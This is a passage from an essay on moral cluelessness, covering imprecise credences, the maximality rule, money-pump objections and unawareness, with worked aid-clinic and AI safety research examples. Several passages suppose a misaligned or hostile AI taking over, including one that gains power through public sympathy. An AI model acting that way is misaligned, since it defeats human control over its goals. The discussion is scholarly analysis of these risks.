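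In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) argues that many apparently complex cases are of this milder kind. If a charity has systematic harmful side effects where it works, researchers can look for them. The charity evaluator GiveWell did this for the Against Malaria Foundation, considering whether its nets would make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distort local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these harms was likely to outweigh the benefit.

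Friederich also thinks that evidence can answer the worry about overpopulation. William Vogt in 1948 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968 predicted that population growth would lead to catastrophe. Since then, people have come to live longer, fewer children die, and the predicted catastrophes haven't happened, largely because farming improved. This is good evidence against the claim that saving lives in poor countries leads quickly to ecological collapse. It is much weaker evidence about whether an additional person makes the world better or worse over several centuries, so a donor could accept all of it and still be unsure whether the whole effect is good or bad.

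Evidence is even harder to get for projects meant to improve the distant future than for a bednet charity, which has a past record that researchers can study. According to Friederich, Greaves suggested in a 2020 lecture that donors could respond to complex cluelessness by choosing such projects, for example ones that reduce the risk of human extinction. Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem. Drawing attention to a neglected danger can show malevolent people how to do great harm. A careful AI developer that tries to outcompete reckless rivals may bring about powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, even a small trial, might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

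### Is the distinction sound?

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even helping an old lady across the road may have systematic effects. She might tell her grandchildren about it to encourage them to help others, and they might grow up more charitable, take an interest in effective altruism and donate to bednet charities. Greaves treats such donations as a complex case. There is no equally plausible story in which walking past the old lady makes her grandchildren more charitable.

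The best reply is that simple cluelessness doesn't require perfect symmetry. Friederich proposes that a case is simple if we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would tend to be *substantially* better. The grandchildren's donations depend on a long chain of unlikely steps, so they may add very little to the expected value of helping. But if the donations could slightly change the chance of human extinction, so many future lives might be at stake that even a tiny probability would matter. Yim may therefore be right that fewer cases are simple than Greaves supposes, though some clearly are, such as a choice between two identical lorries for the same journey. If Yim is right, the agency at the checkpoint is no better off, because its own case remains complex.

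Friederich keeps the distinction but explains it differently, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis that James Woodward later developed. A causal relation is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and insensitive otherwise. The relation between flicking a switch and a lamp turning on is insensitive, because it holds whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Helping an old lady may lead to the birth of a child called Max, but only because countless other things that day happened exactly as they did. Friederich argues that in simple cases the effects that worry us are typically sensitive, like Max's birth. In complex cases they are usually less sensitive, since otherwise we could hardly have specific reasons to expect them. He thinks we can ignore highly sensitive effects because it is arbitrary to call one act "the" cause when so many other events were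 just as necessary.

This test is useful for an agency. A toll could help an armed group buy ammunition in many circumstances, so the agency should take that effect seriously. It can set aside effects such as a patient becoming a warlord through a series of coincidences.

But sensitivity doesn't fully explain why effects cancel, as one of Friederich's own examples shows. Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road, with nothing to suggest which way the harbour is. Whether she catches the boat depends very insensitively on her choice, yet her cluelessness is simple because she has exactly the same evidence about both roads. Friederich considers such cases special and artificial, but they still support Greaves's view that symmetry is what matters. Friederich's point about arbitrary causes also seems to concern responsibility more than value. Max's birth affects how good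 the future is, however many other events it depended on. We can leave it out of the comparison only because a birth like his would have been just as likely if nobody had helped.

Complex cluelessness may also deserve less attention than it gets. Greaves notes that her three conditions hold for many ordinary decisions, such as which job to take, whether to have children or whether a government should raise taxes to pay for schools. There are good arguments on both sides and no standard way of weighing them, but most people use their judgement and aren't greatly troubled. She concludes that either we should worry less about charity too, or her conditions don't capture what bothers people about it. This gives an aid agency reason not to treat its uncertainty as uniquely paralysing, but its judgement could still be wrong, and people who had no part in the decision would suffer as a result.

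Most attempts to make complex cluelessness precise use imprecise credences, which represent a degree of belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) observes that some people don't see why anyone would need these, or how they differ from ordinary uncertainty about a wide range of outcomes. He therefore sketches a formal account that doesn't use them. He distinguishes having no idea what to do from facing a gamble that could turn out very well or very badly, and argues that orthodox decision theory can't handle the first.

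An orthodox theorist can reply that a rational person always has a definite probability for each outcome, even if it is hard to say where it came from, so the expected values follow and nothing special is left to explain. Greaves thinks this reply may be correct. But it would require the clinic's manager to choose a single probability distribution for the harm rate. One even spread gave an expected net value of −110 healthy years, and another gave +37. She could calculate correctly from either, but a colleague who chose the other would have equally good grounds for the opposite decision.

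## Choosing with a range of probabilities

The clinic's manager could keep both distributions and see what follows from each, rather than pick one. Defenders of imprecise credences think this is sometimes the only rational response to the evidence.

### When the evidence supports no single probability

If a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 flips, the probability that it lands heads next is about 50%. Now suppose a stranger hands you a coin that may be heavily biased either way. Someone who always uses a single probability will probably say 50% again. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that nothing you know about this coin favours 50% over 40% or 60%, so your credence should be a range that includes all three.

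In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explores the same idea for decisions about charity. If the evidence doesn't favour one probability function over certain others, a rational person may have to stay neutral by including them all. Greaves thinks this idea is worth investigating but doesn't claim to have established it.

Mogensen (2019) defends it more firmly in *Maximal cluelessness*. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the evidence supports definite probabilities, and uncertainty, where it doesn't. Bednets are his main example of uncertainty. Some studies find that when fewer children die, births fall enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller fall. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, and they cover only the first step in a long chain of effects. Mogensen thinks a single precise probability distribution over all those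 effects would make us look far better informed than we are.

Mogensen knows of no satisfactory general rule for how wide the set should be, so anyone who uses a set has to judge which probability functions belong in it. One proposal is to include every chance that the evidence leaves open, but Mogensen cites a counterexample from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin could have almost any bias, but the probability of heads is exactly 50%.

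### The maximality rule

An action has a different expected value on each function in the set, so "choose the highest expected value" no longer picks out one action. Maximality is the most widely discussed replacement in this debate. Let $R$ be the set of probability functions and $EV_P(A)$ the expected value of action $A$ on function $P$. Then $A$ is permissible if and only if there is no alternative $A'$ such that

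$$EV_P(A') > EV_P(A) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } R.$$

Suppose the probability functions in the manager's set give expected harm rates from 2 to 40. If the armed group would have raised half the money anyway, the clinic's expected value ranges from +80 to −300 healthy years. Doing nothing has a value of zero on every function. Neither option is better on all of them, so both are permissible.

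Suppose the clinic finds a better nurse and its benefit rises from 100 healthy years to 105. Its expected value now runs from +85 to −295, and running the clinic and doing nothing are both still permissible. If the two options had been equally good before, the extra five years would have made running the clinic better. So under maximality, two permissible options needn't be equally good. The charity is required to run the clinic only if the benefit is above 400 healthy years, and required not to run it only if the benefit is below 20.

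Maximality still forbids some choices. If the charity can hire either of two nurses and the armed group gains the same amount either way, the charity must hire the better nurse, because doing so adds five healthy years on every probability function. This holds even though the two clinics' ranges overlap almost completely. The charity should compare the clinics one function at a time, since the harm rate, whatever it is, is the same for both.

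Greaves calls maximality the liberal criterion and compares it with two others. Under her restrictive criterion, an action is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function in the set. This forbids both running the clinic and doing nothing. Under her supervaluational criterion, an action is definitely permissible if no alternative beats it on any function (her formal definition has "all" here, but her verdicts require "any"). It is definitely impermissible if some alternative beats it on each function. Otherwise there is no fact about whether it is permissible, as with both of the manager's options.

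Greaves asks which criterion best explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. If both options are permissible, the manager seems to be in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay. Most people would pick one and feel fine. If both are forbidden, she might as well pick one too. The supervaluational criterion explains the discomfort better, because the manager wants to do what is permissible and there is no fact about what that is. But this favours the criterion only if the discomfort is rational, and Greaves leaves that open.

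Mogensen compares maximality with other rules and finds that it can, awkwardly, permit an option that isn't best on any probability function. Suppose the charity could also run a smaller clinic that provides 45 healthy years and adds $5,000 to the group's funds, half as much as the full-size clinic adds. If the expected harm rate is below 10, the full-size clinic is best. If it is above 10, doing nothing is best. At exactly 10, the smaller clinic loses five healthy years and the other two options break even. Yet maximality permits the smaller clinic, because it is better than the full-size one when the rate is 40 and better than doing nothing when the rate is 2.

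A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one probability function. (Mogensen calls this the liberal rule, although Greaves uses that name for maximality.) The rule forbids choosing the smaller clinic when all three options are available, but permits it when the only alternative is either one of the other two. Mogensen counts this against the rule.

Mogensen also considers a rule that compares only the lowest expected value of each option. Under this rule, the charity should do nothing, since zero is better than −300, however unlikely the manager thinks a harm rate of 40 is. He thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He concludes that maximality is at least as plausible as its rivals, so we shouldn't rely on any conclusion that conflicts with it.

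### Bednets and wishes

One such conclusion is that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better use of money than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that distributing bednets saves the life of a child under five for about $4,480. Peter Singer argues that people who want to do the most good will fund the nets, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

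Mogensen replies that saving a life is better if all else is equal, and here it isn't. His argument has four premises:

1. The donor wants only to do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally.
2. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-term effects.
3. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's set includes at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
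4. Maximality is the correct rule.

So the donor needn't prefer the bednets. If her set also includes probability functions on which the bednets are better, she needn't prefer Make-A-Wish either.

The third premise is less absurd than it may sound, because a tiny effect would be enough. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, saving one child would do more harm than good if it raised the probability of extinction by more than one in ten million billion. No study could detect such a change. Saving children from malaria might raise the risk slightly by straining the environment, or lower it by making societies richer and more stable. Bostrom's estimate assumes that the lives of possible future people count fully, so a donor who gives them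 much less weight has less reason to accept the second premise.

Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the distant future would do better, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims. If he is right, many of the rankings effective altruists use to set priorities lack a justification. He is still inclined to believe these rankings, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them and gives proper weight to both the distant future and our ignorance of it.

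He admits he can't prove the third premise. He relies on the intuition that the donor's probabilities should be very spread out, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who denies it. If the bednets were better on every function, maximality would require the donor to choose them over Make-A-Wish. Adding a third charity could also change the result. If it were better than Make-A-Wish on every function, the donor could no longer choose Make-A-Wish, but might still be free to choose the bednets.

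### The case for a single best guess

The orthodox reply is that a rational person always has definite probabilities. Greaves calls this the "sceptical response". On this view, two people may settle on different probabilities and choose differently, but neither is clueless.

For example, suppose the clinic's manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the harm rate is 2, a 40% chance that it is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 40. Her expected harm rate is 9, so the clinic's expected value is

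$$100 - 10 \times 9 = +10,$$

and she should run it. A colleague agrees about the 50% but thinks that harm rates of 10 and 40 have chances of 30% and 20%. His expected harm rate is 12, which gives

$$100 - 10 \times 12 = -20,$$

and he should keep it closed. They disagree about a tenth of the probability, and it reverses the decision.

Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends single probabilities but finds this reply too glib on its own. He agrees that such cases pose a deeper problem, which he attributes to how easily further thought could change the estimate. The 50% for the coin you have flipped 1,000 times is resilient, because one more flip will hardly affect it, while the 50% for the stranger's coin is fragile, because a few flips could change it a lot. A single probability can't show this difference, but someone who uses single probabilities can still consider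 it when deciding what to investigate.

The manager and her colleague can work out what an investigation is worth. If the charity learned the harm rate before deciding, it would gain 80 healthy years if the rate was 2 and could avoid a loss otherwise. Both give a rate of 2 a probability of 0.5, so deciding with this information is worth $0.5 \times 80 = 40$ healthy years on average. Without it, the manager would act and expect to gain 10 healthy years, while her colleague would do nothing and gain zero. Full information is therefore worth up to 30 healthy years on her probabilities and 40 on his. They disagree about the clinic, but both should want to investigate first if it can be done cheaply.

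Lewis uses fragility to explain the difference between simple and complex cluelessness. No amount of research will tell us whether helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator, so we can ignore the question. But research could change our estimate of whether economic growth is good in the long run. He thinks effective altruists have probably spent too much effort refining estimates of deaths prevented and too little on larger questions like this one. Lewis accepts that a complex question can also be hopeless to investigate, and says we should then be roughly as indifferent to it as we are in simple cases.

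Lewis also objects to using sets of probabilities at all. Under maximality, a single probability function is enough to make two options incomparable, even if the person finds that function much less plausible than the rest. Lewis says we nearly always have some idea of which probabilities are more reasonable, but a plain set of functions leaves this information out. For example, you might admit that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% and still think one figure more sensible.

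Evidence may also fail to narrow the range. Suppose your set for the stranger's coin includes every probability of heads between 0 and 1, and then the coin lands heads 100 times in a row. One function in the set might start out as if you had already seen 1,000 tails, so its probability of heads is still only about 9%. Others could change even less, so the range never narrows. Similarly, a manager could study an armed group for years and still have a function in her set on which the group's harm rate is above 10.

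The manager could leave out the stubborn functions, but Lewis thinks excluding them just because they are stubborn would be ad hoc. Knowing exactly which functions belong in a reasonable set is also hard, and the verdict can depend on one of them. If the highest expected harm rate in her set is 9.9, she must run the clinic, but if it is 10.1, she may do either. Lewis acknowledges that single probabilities are somewhat arbitrary too, but he thinks the problem is smaller for them because an extreme possibility counts only in proportion to its probability.

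Lewis's main evidence comes from political forecasting. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any EU country other than Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries, but he gave a probability of 10%. None scheduled one. His score was 0.02, on a scale where zero is perfect and someone who answers 50% gets 0.5. Someone with a wide range of probabilities might have been unable to say that betting against a referendum at even odds was better than not betting. Across all his forecasts, Lewis averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions.

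These results are a good reason to put a single probability on whether an armed group will launch an attack within a year. They are weaker evidence about effects over several centuries, because nobody has ever scored a forecast that long. Lewis replies that the difference is only one of degree, since political forecasts also depend on long chains of uncertain inferences. Trammell, whom he quotes, suggests that we must think about a question for some minimum time before our guesses do better than chance, and that this minimum could be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. The forecasting results show that it is short for questions about next year's politics.

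The dispute therefore depends on whether our hunches about remote effects contain any information. If they are even slightly better than chance, following them will do better on average than picking at random among the options maximality permits. Otherwise, following them gains nothing, and using a precise probability only hides how arbitrary the choice was.

### Losing out through a series of choices

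Another objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can end up with something clearly worse than they started with. Suppose the charity already runs the clinic that provides 105 healthy years. Maximality permits it to close the clinic, because running it and doing nothing are incomparable. If the charity is later offered the version that provides 100, maximality permits it to accept for the same reason. After these two permissible choices, the charity has a clinic that is five healthy years worse under every probability function.

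Philosophers call this kind of objection a money-pump argument because, in the classic version, a trader makes money from the victim's swaps. In 2022, Johan Gustafsson discussed money pumps for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that these arguments need more assumptions than the best money pumps against circular preferences.

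Mogensen discusses a related problem from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the probability of a claim ranges from 20% to 80%, and you know you will be offered two bets in a row. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value on some probability functions in your set, so maximality permits you to refuse both. Someone with a single probability would always take at least one, because the first is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%.

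A defender of maximality can reply that you should apply it to whole plans. Taking both bets is better than taking neither on every function, so a plan to refuse both is impermissible. Likewise, keeping the better clinic is better on every function than closing it and opening the worse one. Mogensen notes that this reply means denying that a series of rational choices is always rational. A contributor to *why not subagents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that someone who follows one rule for incomplete preferences can avoid such losses if they look ahead. Bradley argues in *Pick the sugar* that a person who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari can still be rational over a series of choices.

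The crucial premise is that what you may do now depends only on the options you have now. Anyone who rejects it can avoid the losses, but then a charity that has closed the better clinic may not be allowed to open the worse one, while a new charity with the same options and evidence may open it. This is a little strange, because if only future consequences matter, it is hard to see why the charities' histories should make a difference. Using single probabilities doesn't always prevent the losses either, since an organisation could close the better clinic under one manager and open the worse one under the next if the two managers had different probabilities.

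### What a better-informed chooser would prefer

Incomparable options also lead to a conflict between two attractive ideas about uncertainty. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who has no preference between two items, $A$ and $B$, and whom a small bonus doesn't sway. This person prefers $A^+$, which is $A$ with a bonus, to plain $A$, but has no preference between $A^+$ and $B$. The same is true of $B^+$ and $A$. A fair coin then decides what each of two options gives:

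| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $A$ | $B$ |
| Sweetened | $B^+$ | $A^+$ |

The sweetened option seems better, because both options give an even chance of $A$ or $B$ and only the sweetened one adds a bonus. But if this person could see how the coin landed, they would have no preference between what the two options give. If we may always defer to the preferences we would have with more information, they don't have to choose the sweetened option.

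Francis and Gustafsson argue against a general rule of deferring to our better-informed selves. Suppose two options give the same prize, but one adds a bonus if a coin lands heads and the other adds it if the coin lands tails. You know that you would prefer one of them if you could see the coin, yet you should be indifferent now. You may also know that, with full information, you would prefer either betting on heads or betting on tails to not betting, and still be right not to bet. So anyone who thinks we should copy our better-informed selves only when they lack a preference needs to explain why that case is special.

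Maximality favours the sweetened option. Suppose the plain option is to run the original clinic on heads and do nothing on tails. The sweetened option is to hand out medicines worth five healthy years on heads, and to run the improved clinic on tails. The medicines bring the armed group nothing. If $k$ is the expected harm rate on one of the functions, the two expected values are

$$\text{plain} = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 10k), \qquad \text{sweetened} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(105 - 10k).$$

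The sweetened option is five healthy years better whatever $k$ is, so maximality requires the charity to choose it. But if the charity saw how the coin landed before choosing, maximality would permit either option. A defender of maximality therefore has to reject the general principle of deference.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a similar case to argue that options are never incomparable in value. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly improved. In one lottery, a coin toss determines which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In a second lottery, both get the improved artist's life on heads and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery seems better overall because it is better for each person, giving each an even chance of the improved artist's life instead of the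 ordinary one.

But no possible outcome of the second lottery is better than any possible outcome of the first. According to a principle called Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. By this principle, the second lottery isn't better. If the principle is true, and a lottery that is better for everyone is better overall, then the two lives can't have been incomparable.

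Believers in incomparability can reject either principle. Tarsney and colleagues think Negative Dominance is the more natural one to give up, though this also means no longer deferring to one's better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson offer an example against it. One job offer pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another pays either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, depending on a coin flip. The second offer averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first is better on both counts. Someone who values money and holidays at a constant rate could sensibly prefer the first offer, even if they couldn't rank it against either possible outcome of the second.

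Harvey Lederman shows in separate work that, when preferences are incomplete, Negative Dominance also conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence. Independence is roughly the principle that a preference between two options should stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. He has developed a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence, so someone who finds Negative Dominance more convincing can keep it.

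The argument about artists and bankers concerns lives that remain incomparable even when we know everything about them. The clinic's manager has a different problem, because learning the harm rate would tell her whether to run the clinic. So she could accept that all outcomes are comparable in value and still use a set of probabilities, as long as she doesn't extend Negative Dominance from outcomes to actions with uncertain results.

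## Effects nobody has thought of yet

The clinic's manager doesn't know the harm rate, but she knows there is one and can list possible values for it. Other effects of her clinic may never have occurred to her. Philosophers call this unawareness, which *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) defines as the inability to entertain, and hence to believe, certain propositions. Someone who has never thought of an outcome has no opinion about how likely it is, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

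The anti-poverty programme in the Philippines led to extra casualties, an effect that would have been easy to miss in advance. Someone planning a similar programme might estimate the probability of theft, extortion and waste. If it never occurred to them that insurgents might attack to stop the programme from succeeding, they would leave out the resulting casualties, however good their other estimates were.

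This is different from ordinary uncertainty. Someone about to roll a die doesn't know the result, but can list all six possibilities and say what each would be worth. With unawareness, the list is incomplete. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all, "anything else", at the end. Suppose the outcomes on the manager's list are worth 20 healthy years on average, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of something she hasn't listed. If the unlisted outcomes are worth $v$ on average, the clinic's expected value is

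$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1v = 18 + 0.1v,$$

which is positive when $v$ is above −180. She can probably live with a rough guess of 10%. It is much harder to say whether outcomes she can't describe are worth more than −180.

Unawareness also covers outcomes that people have thought of only in outline. "Al-Shabaab loses control of the district" could mean that a competent local government takes over, that two militias fight over the town or that a worse group moves in. The manager might give a sensible probability that Al-Shabaab loses control and still have little idea how good or bad that would be.

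### An argument in three premises

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a series of essays, argues that unawareness undermines nearly every attempt to do good on the largest scale. His target is impartial altruism, which aims to make things better for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In June 2026 he restated the argument in a summary called *Cluelessness*, like Greaves's paper. It has three premises:

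1. **Normative.** To justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good by a rule of thumb.
2. **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no good argument for expecting that idealised self to rank the first action higher, lower or equal. We shouldn't invent a precise expected value, and we shouldn't force ourselves to make a "best guess" either.
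3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

This is narrower than the claim that nothing we do matters. A person can still have good reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to look after their family. The claim is also only about what we can know now. When a reader asked about this, DiGiovanni said that we are probably clueless about every comparison at present, but that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might plausibly allow some comparisons.

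People who reject the conclusion still have a reason to work out which premise is false. If the normative premise is false because bracketing allows us to set aside effects we are clueless about, we should arguably concentrate on near-term problems. If the conceptual premise is false and we should always go with our best guess, we have to include even very strange considerations in that guess. An altruist who carries on as before may be relying on both answers at once.

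The empirical premise rests partly on the history of sign-flipping considerations, which are facts or arguments whose discovery makes an apparently good action look bad, or the reverse. For example, some people want to campaign for the welfare of AI systems that may turn out to be conscious. DiGiovanni suggests that a hostile AI might find it easier to take over if the public sympathised with it. A campaigner who learns of this has to reconsider the campaign and wonder what else she has missed. DiGiovanni thinks effective altruists have made such discoveries often enough to expect more.

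### How the comparison works

DiGiovanni proposes a way to evaluate actions despite unawareness. It is closely related to imprecise credences and the maximality rule, but it also allows the outcomes themselves to be vague.

He starts with the coarse hypotheses we are aware of, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over", and adds a catch-all for everything else. (A misaligned system is one whose goals conflict with those its makers intended.) He then considers finer versions of each hypothesis. In one version of the takeover, the AI fills all the space it can reach with paperclips. In another, it does something similar but leaves humans 1% of that space.

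Each finer version then gets a precise value. Since we can't say exactly how likely each version is, we use a set of probability distributions. In DiGiovanni's example, one distribution gives the first version a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and another reverses them. If the first version were worth 0 and the second 1, a takeover would be worth 0.2 on the first distribution and 0.8 on the second.

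Finally, we calculate each action's expected value under every distribution in the set. As with maximality, one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

Whether this procedure makes most actions incomparable depends on how wide the set is, and DiGiovanni gives two reasons for making it very wide.

The outcomes we have thought of may be a biased sample. People who like to act may more readily think of ways acting helps, and cautious people of ways it backfires. What comes to mind also depends on what we have read and whom we talk to. So the outcomes we haven't thought of could be much better or much worse than the ones we have, and we don't know how to correct for this.

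The other reason is that dividing outcomes more finely soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ categories. Even then, a category such as "AI systems are conscious, the public doesn't believe it and the systems are fairly cooperative" leaves out most of what would determine how good that future is, so each category needs its own catch-all.

### A worked case

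DiGiovanni applies the method to AI safety research. He supposes that the research matters mainly because it changes which of four long-term futures gets locked in (becomes more or less permanent). In three of them, a civilisation from Earth spreads into space with the values of either rogue AIs, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans. The fourth is the catch-all. His ranges are as follows.

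| Future | Change in its probability due to the research | Value if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the research is the change in each future's probability multiplied by its value, added up over the four futures. In one combination, the research makes a rogue AI future less likely by 0.02. Of this, 0.01 goes to benevolent humans, 0.001 to malevolent humans and 0.009 to the catch-all. With values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 for the four futures in the order of the table, the net effect is

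$$-0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 2 + 0.001 \times (-0.2) + 0.009 \times 0 = +0.0058.$$

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the effect becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs, and the sign changes in each.

| What changes | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a benevolent human future falls from 2 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes a rogue AI future more likely by 0.005, instead of less likely by 0.005, and takes the difference from the catch-all | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
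| Most of the probability that benevolent humans would have gained goes to the catch-all instead | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

Since the research comes out ahead on some combinations and behind on others, DiGiovanni's rule makes it incomparable with doing nothing.

He says that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", so they can't show that AI safety research might do harm. But anyone who accepts ranges this wide, and the rule that an action is better only if it does better across all of them, has to accept that neither action can be called better. The numbers also help locate the disagreement, because someone who thinks the research is clearly good has to say which of these combinations is unreasonable.

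The first pair is perhaps the easiest to challenge, because DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that the value of each future can vary independently of the others. This allows a rogue AI future to be worth 0.7 while a benevolent human one is worth 0.2, but some of the same facts may determine both values. For instance, if filling the universe with happy beings is easy, both futures might be better. Someone who thinks benevolent humans would always do at least as well as rogue AIs could therefore reject the figure of −0.0122.

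That wouldn't be enough to defend the research, since the benevolent future is already worth more than the rogue one in the other two pairs. Even in the first pair, with the other numbers unchanged, the benevolent future would have to be worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to it. To show that the research is good on every distribution, we would need to know what becomes more likely when a rogue AI future becomes less likely.

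### A good target and a reliable way to move it

The three pairs in the table illustrate a distinction that DiGiovanni credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good. It has implementation robustness if it does change the target in that direction, without changing other things in ways that could outweigh the benefit. The first pair concerns outcome robustness, and the other two concern implementation robustness.

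People often argue for an intervention by describing how bad the outcome it aims to prevent would be. That establishes only the first kind of robustness. Hardly anyone doubts that reducing starvation in southern Somalia would be good, at least if nothing else changed. But an agency can fail to reduce starvation, or reduce it in a way that prolongs the war.

A harmful actor is a particular threat to implementation robustness because it can respond to the help. Mosquitoes may evolve resistance to an insecticide, but they can't deliberately thwart a charity's plans. An armed group can raise its tolls, seize the food or attack the project. A reckless AI developer might become complacent once a safety technique is available, which could make a rogue AI more likely. Safety research might also affect something other than its target, for example by intensifying a race between states and leading to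 a war.

Harmful actors also have a motive to find responses that the helper hasn't thought of, since the helper won't have guarded against them. This is some reason to expect the unlisted responses of an armed group to be worse than its listed ones. But villagers, honest officials and careful developers also improvise, and the helper may have overlooked some of their responses too, so the argument doesn't settle whether the unlisted effects are bad overall.

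### How far a reasonable range can reach

Greaves and William MacAskill reject such wide ranges in a 2021 paper that DiGiovanni quotes. They don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes even one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. That would be far worse than GiveWell's 2018 estimate for bednets. DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how easily these efforts could backfire.

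The lower limit of 0.001 is close to zero when the stakes are so large, so it is less cautious than it may look. Suppose $10^{15}$ future lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe. Then $100 saves 0.001 lives if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in $10^{18}$, and loses 0.001 lives if it raises the chance by the same amount. No one could tell these cases apart by studying the project. Greaves and MacAskill can exclude values below 0.001 only if they are confident that every reasonable person would think the work helps on balance.

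In several models of AI competition, help can increase the risk of disaster, so it seems too strong to call every pessimistic probability function unreasonable. But the same models also include many cases in which help reduces the risk. A person could reasonably think that AI safety research is probably good while keeping some pessimistic functions in her set. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one such function is enough to make the research incomparable with doing nothing.

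Greaves and MacAskill also deny that unawareness poses a special problem for expected value, since we lack information about consequences in ordinary cases too and can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers in *Cluelessness* that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing. An impartial altruist cares about fine details, such as how many beings there are and how well their lives go, and "humans spread into space" doesn't specify them.

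This seems to describe the difficulty correctly, but it doesn't obviously rule out a precise estimate. People often put prices on vaguely described things. An insurer might cover a factory against "all other risks" without listing them. But the insurer can look at past claims, whereas nobody has records of how earlier interstellar civilisations turned out.

### Best guesses and slightly reliable hunches

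If we must act anyway, it seems natural to go with our best guess. The AI researcher Nate Soares makes this point with a scenario in which someone holds a gun to your head and demands a precise number. He argues that even if you hate having to choose one, you should choose it as well as you can.

DiGiovanni accepts that we have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice, but in *Cluelessness* he denies that having to choose gives us an impartial reason to prefer one option over the other. Similarly, a traveller looking for the harbour has to take one of the roads at an unmarked fork, but that gives her no evidence about which one leads there.

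Gregory Lewis makes a better argument for best guesses by appealing to forecasting records. If our guesses about which actions are better are even slightly more accurate than chance, they should give us a reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of their accuracy about what is best for the whole universe. Short-term forecasting provides some weak evidence, but we also have explicit models that give conflicting results and reasons to suspect bias. It is unclear how to weigh these against one another, and a hunch about how to do so would only be another piece of evidence whose weight is unclear.

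If our hunches are right slightly less than half the time, perhaps because we tend to think of the wrong considerations, we would do better on average by picking at random. DiGiovanni only has to show that we can't rule out that our hunches are this bad.

Lewis also argues that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this is circular. To say which method does better on average, we must choose which problems to include and how much each counts. If we choose elections and wars, we assume that decisions about the far future are similar enough for the results to carry over. The objection is fair for the far future, but an agency forecasting attacks a month ahead can test its methods on what happened to recent convoys.

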